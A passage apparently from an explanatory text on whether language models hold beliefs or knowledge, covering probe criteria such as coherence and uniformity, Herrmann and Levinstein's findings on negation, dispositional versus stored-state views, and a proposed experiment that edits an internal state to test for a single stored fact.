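| Coherence | It marks "Merrow was born in Lund" and "Lund is Merrow's birthplace" alike, and their denials the opposite way |
| Uniformity | It works the same way for birthplaces as for the sizes of numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it when choosing what to write |

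All four criteria are matters of degree. Coherence covers rewording, but it concerns what a probe reads inside the model rather than the model's answers. Some probes have failed this test badly. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took a probe that was more than 80% accurate on common facts and added statements containing "not", and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

They also argue that coherence alone is too weak a test, because other properties pass it too. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe would also stay the same when a statement is reworded. Five matching answers about Merrow have the same weakness, since a bare association could also produce them.

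Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it only predicts the next word, so this objection doesn't rule out searching for them. A system's goal, they reply, doesn't determine how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models do something similar.

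If knowing is a disposition, five correct answers are a small sample of the knowledge itself. They support the claim that the model can answer direct questions about Merrow's birthplace, but a tester who wants to claim more has to test the model in more kinds of context. If knowing is a stored state, the answers are only indirect evidence of that state, and the tester still has to rule out other causes for them.

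The two views differ on Li's memory table, which has a separate entry for each of 20 phrasings. On the first view, the table had a narrow but real ability to answer those 20 questions. On the second, five entries that lead to the same answer do not count as one stored fact.

An experiment could tell these cases apart. The tester would find the internal state that produces the answer to one phrasing, change it so that the model says "Oslo", and ask the other questions again. If a single stored fact produces all the answers, the answers to the other four phrasings should change to "Oslo", and the answer about the country should change to "Norway". In a memory like Li's, only the answers to phrasings that lead to the altered entry would change.
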